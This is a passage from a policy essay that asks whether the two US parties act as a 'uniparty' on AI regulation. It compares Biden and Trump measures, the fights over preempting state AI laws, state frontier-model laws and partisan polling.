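| Antitrust | Inherited cases continued and new ones filed | Cases continued, with milder demands on AI investments | Changed in degree |
| Chip sales to China | Strict limits on performance | Higher limits, with conditions and a 25% duty | Changed in degree |
| Chip sales to other countries | Worldwide licences and caps | Framework dropped, with some narrower controls later | Reversed |
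| Data centres | Federal land with clean power conditions | Federal land with faster permits and fewer conditions | Changed in degree |
| Military adoption | Faster adoption with some banned uses | Faster adoption with fewer limits | Changed in degree |

By this count, two policies continued, six changed in degree and three were reversed. If continuity scores zero, a change in degree half a point and a reversal one point, the total is 6 out of 11, or 55% of the greatest possible change.

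A supporter of the uniparty claim might count only the testing body, research computing, data centres, military adoption and sales to China, and get a score of 30%. An opponent might count reporting, civil rights, consumer protection and the two chip policies, and get 80%. Both lists look reasonable, and every verdict in them is correct.

Giving every row equal weight is also hard to defend. The reporting duty matters most to someone who fears catastrophic misuse of AI, and civil rights enforcement to someone rejected for a job by a computer. For Nvidia, export policy probably matters more than all the other rows together. The parties agreed most on subjects that are also worth a great deal to the companies, such as building data centres and supplying the military. This is the best support for the uniparty argument, but only as a claim about those subjects.

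### Mild limits and a common rival

Critics can reply that even Trump's reversals were small because Biden had asked for so little. Biden's order made companies report test results but didn't require their models to pass any test. When he signed it, no publicly known model had reached the order's reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in training. Common Wealth calls the order ultimately "harmless to Big Tech power", despite its restrictions and compliance costs. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, writing in *Common Dreams* (2026), is hardest on Trump but also complains that Democrats have relied too often on commissions, task forces and studies.

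Both administrations also favoured American technology companies. When Biden signed his order, Vice President Kamala Harris said that American companies "lead the world in AI innovation". His administration subsidised American chip factories and restricted Chinese rivals, and Trump's threatened tariffs on countries that tax American technology companies. On the "uniparty" view, the parties disagree only about how to help the industry.

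Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) argues that both candidates wanted the United States to lead in AI but disagreed about safety standards and public investment. The shared goal is weak evidence of a uniparty, since nearly every government wants its own companies to succeed.

The reversals also changed what companies could legally do and where they could sell. Under Biden, a developer that ignored the reporting requirement would have defied a demand under the Defense Production Act, but after January 2025 developers no longer had to report. The effect on the market was larger. Reuters reported in May 2025 that the United States had a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. Each year's imports would be ten times the basic limit that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the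 country through 2027.

The industry evidently saw a difference too. Marc Andreessen and other investors protested against Biden's AI policy, and Andreessen then "went all in for Trump", as Mike Masnick of Techdirt put it in a remark quoted in The Week's *AI*. The critics are right that Biden's limits were mild, but the difference between mild limits and none can still be worth a lot of money to the companies concerned.

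### Is Trump's model review Biden's policy again?

By the spring of 2026, the Trump administration, which had repealed Biden's reporting requirement, wanted to see new models before release, largely because Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Goldman reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said developers should release such models only once they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, called the change "a 180". The June order on voluntary access and the directive against Anthropic's models followed.

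The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted officials to know what the most powerful models can do, and both relied on the same testing body and on similar promises from companies. In July 2023 Biden obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to test their models before release and let outsiders take part. The White House Accord of September 2026 repeats that approach and adds auditors and deadlines.

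The instruments are quite different, however.

| | Biden's reporting duty | Trump's model review in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Voluntary framework, backed in practice by export controls |
| Which models | Those above a published computing threshold | Those that officials judge powerful enough |
| What companies do | Report plans, security measures and test results | Give officials early access, and sometimes limit or delay release |
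| Can officials stop a release? | Not under this duty | Yes, as the directive against Anthropic showed |
| Can outsiders read the rules? | Yes | Only in part |

Biden's duty was stricter on paper because companies had to comply with it, but Trump's officials have interfered more with what companies may sell. Masnick calls the new policy more "stringent and compliance-oriented" than Biden's. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 under pressure from the administration but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

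*What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, an Out of Control newsletter article that opposes licensing, argues that the June directive was worse than a formal licence. A drug company at least knows what it must prove, whereas Anthropic lost a product over concerns that officials had not explained in public. The article also speculates that the precedent could help Anthropic, although the directive first hurt the company, because Anthropic might later offer a proper licensing system as the sensible alternative.

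Biden had also planned to use export controls on AI models. The Diffusion Rule would have required licences to send the most advanced weights abroad, under published criteria. Trump's Commerce Department used export powers against two particular models in June 2026. Five months later it deleted Biden's general control on weights, along with the published criteria, but kept the power to intervene.

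The two administrations therefore came to agree on the problem that model review should address, but not on the method. The timing also counts against the claim that the parties had agreed all along. Trump's officials went more than a year without a reporting duty and changed their minds only when a new model, Mythos, alarmed them. A Democratic administration might have reacted in much the same way, but it would already have had a reporting system in place.

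## Votes, state laws and public opinion within the two parties

A president can change much of AI policy alone, as Trump did in January 2025, so comparing presidents reveals little about the rest of their parties. Members of Congress, governors and state legislators have also had to take positions on AI, and their main dispute has been over whether the federal government should preempt state AI laws. This dispute is a good test of the uniparty claim because several of the largest technology companies clearly wanted one outcome, and politicians of both parties had to choose in public.

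### The fight over state AI laws

| Date | Attempt | What it would do | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Trump's tax and budget bill | Halt state AI regulation for ten years | House passed it, Senate removed it 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Annual defence bill | Override most state AI laws without new federal rules | Republican leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive order | Challenge state laws in court and withhold federal money | In force |
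| March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a light national standard | No law passed |
| June 2026 | Bipartisan House draft | Override some state laws for three years and set federal rules | Sponsors rewrote it |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement | Treat state laws that conflict with federal rules as preempted | Proposed only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar new state duties in three areas and set federal rules | In committee, with another rewrite under way |

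The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's technology advisers, supported it too. Anthropic did not support it, and Dario Amodei called a ten-year ban too blunt.

The House passed the bill as a whole by 215 votes to 214, so the vote is poor evidence that a majority wanted the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, voted yes but said afterwards that she hadn't known the provision was in the bill and would have voted no because of it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

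Opposition grew once people noticed the provision. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium For Now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Republican senators who opposed it argued that it would endanger jobs, infringe on states' rights and allow deepfake videos to spread, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and privacy, agreed with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws. The deal collapsed during an all-night session. Blackburn then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing to remove the moratorium, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to do so.

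The industry tried again that autumn, when its allies sought to add preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Insurance Journal's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) describes "a powerful coalition of tech companies" backed by Sacks. The US Chamber of Commerce also supported a moratorium, and a technology trade group estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, according to S&P Global (2025). In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, replied that it was "a terrible provision and should remain OUT", as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

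### How to read a 99–1 vote

All but one of the 53 Republican senators and all 47 senators who sat with the Democrats voted to remove the provision, which was the companies' top priority, from the president's bill. The companies lost while their allies held the White House and both chambers, which is evidence against the claim that they control Congress. Party loyalty doesn't fully explain the result either, because nearly all the Republicans voted against part of their own president's bill.

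But the vote overstates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove his own provision once it was certain to lose, and kept campaigning for preemption afterward. Cissy Jackson, a lawyer writing for the Federal Bar Association, suggested senators might have had "99 different reasons" (Jackson (2025), in *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*). Some wanted strict AI rules, some wanted to protect a particular law at home, and some probably didn't want to be on the losing side. If the deal between Blackburn and Cruz had held, the Senate might have passed a five-year version on a nearly party-line vote.

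The companies and their White House allies had enough agenda-setting power to get a far-reaching provision into a must-pass bill and through the House. They lost when the provision became widely known, as Peltzman's theory would predict. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* gives a narrower explanation, that legislators would not override state laws without a meaningful federal standard to replace them. Both explanations could be right, because a federal standard would make preemption easier to defend to voters.

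### The executive order and its limits

Trump announced a "ONE RULE" executive order on AI within days of the second defeat, according to StateScoop. He signed it on 11 December 2025. An executive order can't cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. So Trump used the order to create a Justice Department task force to sue states, and to threaten to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

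The order does not seem to have discouraged many states. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) found that Republican state lawmakers were also facing pushback from the White House.

Colorado is the best evidence that federal pressure worked, although lawsuits over its AI law may have hastened changes that would have happened anyway. In 2024 the state passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. The Democratic governor, Jared Polis, asked legislators to revise the law when he signed it, and they had postponed it before Trump's order. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Polis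 signed a weaker one based mainly on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### A bipartisan bill with few friends

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft that combined federal AI rules with a three-year override of some state laws. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats supported it. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Twelve days later,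 104 Democratic state legislators, 98 Republicans and one independent asked Congress to remove the override, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The override therefore had bipartisan support from a few members of Congress and bipartisan opposition from state legislators who didn't want to lose their powers.

The sponsors returned in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that Biden's order used, and adds duties as developers get bigger. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out the main ones:

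- All frontier developers would publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks.
- Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would also need a public safety plan and a yearly independent audit.
- Those that had spent $10 billion, and had revenues above $5 billion, would need a government-licensed body to check continuously that their safeguards were adequate.

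The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model, initially for up to 45 days, if it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. If the developer asked for a hearing, the government would have to justify the order, and the developer could appeal to the courts. No federal official could restrict a model on those grounds in any other way, so a secret directive like the one against Anthropic in June would be much harder to issue.

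This bill gives companies the relief they want from different duties in each state. Its preemption clause targets the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But it is stricter than the draft Anthropic circulated on licences for evaluators and the power to block a model.

After Democrats won both houses in November, Trahan proposed changing the preemption clause to a floor, which would let states enforce laws that protect people more than the federal law does. If federal law gave developers 15 days to report an accident, for example, a state could still require a report within three, which a ceiling would forbid. A floor is much less useful to a company that wants a single set of rules.

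Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, also wants evaluators to work inside the largest laboratories and the government to be able to order specific corrections. She asked for more after her party won more seats, as we would expect if elections matter. But the current Congress ends in early January, so the bill will have to start again. Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects the veto threat to favour lighter rules.

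### California, New York and Illinois

Congress has not passed binding safety rules for frontier models, but states have. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, a year earlier.

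Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI asked California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead of adding its own, and several technology trade groups opposed the bill. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits, which companies had resisted as too burdensome in earlier disputes. Democrats' majorities in California are large enough to pass the law without Republican votes, so its passage is weak evidence about Republicans.

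New York's RAISE Act is better evidence. It passed in June 2025 by 58 votes to 1 in the state Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. Yet the Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, signed it only after legislators agreed to make it more like California's law. The changes cut the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the final version, although OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against Alex Bores.

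These changes would count as what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture if the governors made them because of lobbying and the original texts were better for the public. Hochul could argue that matching California's rules made New York's cheaper to follow and easier to enforce.

The industry's success in opposing audits did not last. In 2026 Illinois passed a law similar to California's and New York's but added a yearly independent audit of whether developers follow their own safety policies. According to ABC News, legislators supported the law almost unanimously, including members of Trump's party. The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord now include audits too.

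In both parties, governors have been more cautious than legislators about regulating AI. Newsom, Hochul and Polis all vetoed or weakened AI bills, Janet Mills of Maine did the same to the data centre moratorium, and Virginia's Republican governor, Glenn Youngkin, vetoed a bill on AI discrimination in 2025. This fits Horowitz's argument that party leaders side with the industry against lower-ranking politicians. But governors also compete with other states for investment, and voters blame them when it goes elsewhere, so they may favour lighter rules even without lobbying.

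### Alliances across the parties

Hawley works with several Democrats on AI, and his position is closer to that of Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, than to that of Kat Cammack, a House Republican. He and Blumenthal have proposed that the government evaluate advanced models for serious risks, and in June 2026 he and Elizabeth Warren signed a letter demanding that data centres disclose their energy use. In March, after a jury found Meta and YouTube liable for making their products addictive, he called for Congress to ban AI chatbots for minors. Cammack said the verdict was not a "bombshell", according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026).

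Other alliances favour the industry's growth. Cantwell and Blackburn, who led the vote against the moratorium, have also joined two other senators in sponsoring a bill to keep the United States ahead of China in AI. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why*, an article by the consultancy Penta Group, calls such pairings coalitions of convenience that could break up when the subject moves from disclosure to enforcement. That seems right, since Hawley and Warren can both ask how much power a data centre uses without agreeing on who should pay for it.

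The dispute between technology companies and organised labour also crosses party lines. In March 2026 companies including OpenAI and Google paid for a forum in Washington at which executives, Trump officials and members of Congress praised AI. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, spoke there. Two days later the AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, held a conference on protecting workers from AI. Its president, Liz Shuler, told Birnbaum and Seddiq that technology companies were "basically running our government" (*AI schism grips Washington as Tech, Labor vie for upper hand*). Some Democrats agree with her, while others attend the industry's events. The Miami Herald's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* describes a similar division between congressional Democrats who want to compromise and those who want sweeping regulation.

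Researchers can measure agreement between the parties using votes or bill sponsorship. For votes, a simple measure is the difference between the percentages of Republicans and Democrats who voted yes, which was only two percentage points when the Senate removed the moratorium. For sponsorship, it is the share of a bill's sponsors who belong to the party with fewer sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists three Republican and two Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, so that share is 40%, close to the maximum of 50%.

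Famous examples like these probably make the parties look more united than they are. Party leaders decide which bills reach a vote and often choose ones that will pass easily, which may help explain why a House committee approved an AI security bill by 29 to 0 in June. A fairer test would compare the sponsors of every AI bill in a Congress with those of bills on other subjects. American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* records sponsors and the number of cosponsors, so researchers would mainly need to add each cosponsor's party. They would also need to separate bills the industry wants from those it opposes, since only agreement on the first kind would support the claim that the two parties act as one in serving the companies.

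### The turn against data centres

Politicians of both parties once competed to attract data centres. Republicans' public statements about them turned sharply negative in the six months to August 2026, according to The Washington Post's *Republicans and Democrats now agree on this issue* (2026). Democrats were already critical. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez has attacked data centres for their water use, while James Fishback, a Republican who ran for governor of Florida, wanted to ban their construction.

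The speed of the change is evidence that politicians were following voters. Technology companies were spending more on lobbying and campaigns in those months, so if donors decided what politicians say, Republican statements should have become friendlier to them.

But politicians can criticize without acting, as the unkept promise on tax breaks in Ohio showed. In late September, the only AI measure that Congress could plausibly pass before the elections was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Researchers could test whether critics meant what they said by comparing their statements with their later votes on tax breaks, permits and electricity prices.

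Voters had more direct power in local ballots. In November, people in ten states voted on more than 40 data centre measures and chose limits in all but one, by Trahan's count. Trahan takes the results as a demand for AI rules in general, which goes too far. Someone who votes against a data centre may be worried about noise, water or an electricity bill and have no opinion on how the government should test AI models.

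### What voters in each party want

In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow". About eight in ten thought it "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that concern about speed was bipartisan and that few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

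The figure depends on the poll. A September survey described in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast, well below the 64% in the other poll, which sampled all adults. Small differences in the answer choices can also change the results.

Partisan differences do exist, but they are modest. Penta Group compares Democrats and Republicans on five subjects.

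| Subject of the question | Pollster | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|
| Where data centres may be built | Heatmap News | 11 points |
| Who is to blame for rising electricity costs | Pew Research Center | 11 points |
| Requiring a safety review before companies release new models | AI Policy Institute | 12 points |
| Trust in the government to regulate AI | Pew Research Center | 13 points |
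| Worry about losing one's own job | Reuters/Ipsos | 14 points |

In the Heatmap poll, 66% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans supported a national moratorium on data centres. Penta Group argues that the parties agree on physical matters, such as water and power, and differ on abstract ones, such as trust and jobs. The numbers hardly support that, because the largest and smallest gaps between the parties differ by only three points, which could easily be chance.

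These results suggest that the public is not deeply polarised on AI and that the parties' AI policies do not simply reflect their voters' views. Trump has made faster development and overriding state laws central to his AI policy, while many Republican voters want the industry to slow down. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. This gap between leaders and voters is better evidence for the uniparty critique than any of the roll-call votes, although Democratic leaders have moved closer to voters since the summer.

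### Capture or ordinary deadlock

Large majorities want stricter rules, but Congress has not passed any for frontier models. Critics can reasonably ask whether companies are the reason, although Congress usually enacts only 1% to 2% of the bills its members introduce. At that rate, the at least 99 AI bills counted by the watchdog POGO would produce one or two laws. In January 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had signed the previous May. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Large technology companies had supported the act, so its passage is also consistent with the idea that Congress passes only what the industry will accept.

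Deadlock has also hurt the companies' own bills. The 2025 government shutdown delayed both Hawley's proposal to evaluate risky models and Cruz's proposal to exempt AI developers from some rules while they test products, according to R Street Institute's *Shutdown could delay Congress ‘getting serious’ about AI policy*. In March 2026, Sacks predicted bipartisan AI legislation within months. By August, no general framework had left committee in either chamber, and leaders of both parties had responded coolly to the June draft, saying they wanted something more robust, as The Center Square reported.

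Public agreement also gives lawmakers limited guidance on the details of a law. Voters who want a safety review may disagree about who should conduct it, what tests a model must pass and whether states may require more. Similarly, Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator who supports some preemption, said in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026) that even politicians who agreed with her had not settled how much preemption there should be.

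Deadlock does not affect all companies equally. While states had few AI laws, a company that opposed regulation could win by keeping Congress from acting. Now that California, New York and Illinois have their own laws, such a company needs Congress to preempt them, and Congress has refused twice. The record since 2025 therefore fits deadlock better than capture, at least on preemption. It is weaker evidence about safety rules, because either deadlock or successful lobbying would result in Congress passing none.

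The new Congress could make it clearer whether the parties differ on AI regulation. Democrats will no longer need Republican leaders' permission to bring a bill to a vote. If they hold a vote and Trump vetoes the bill, the parties will have acted differently on the main question in AI regulation. If companies lobby against a strict bill and Democratic leaders then quietly drop it despite having enough votes to pass it, the critics will have much better evidence than they have now.
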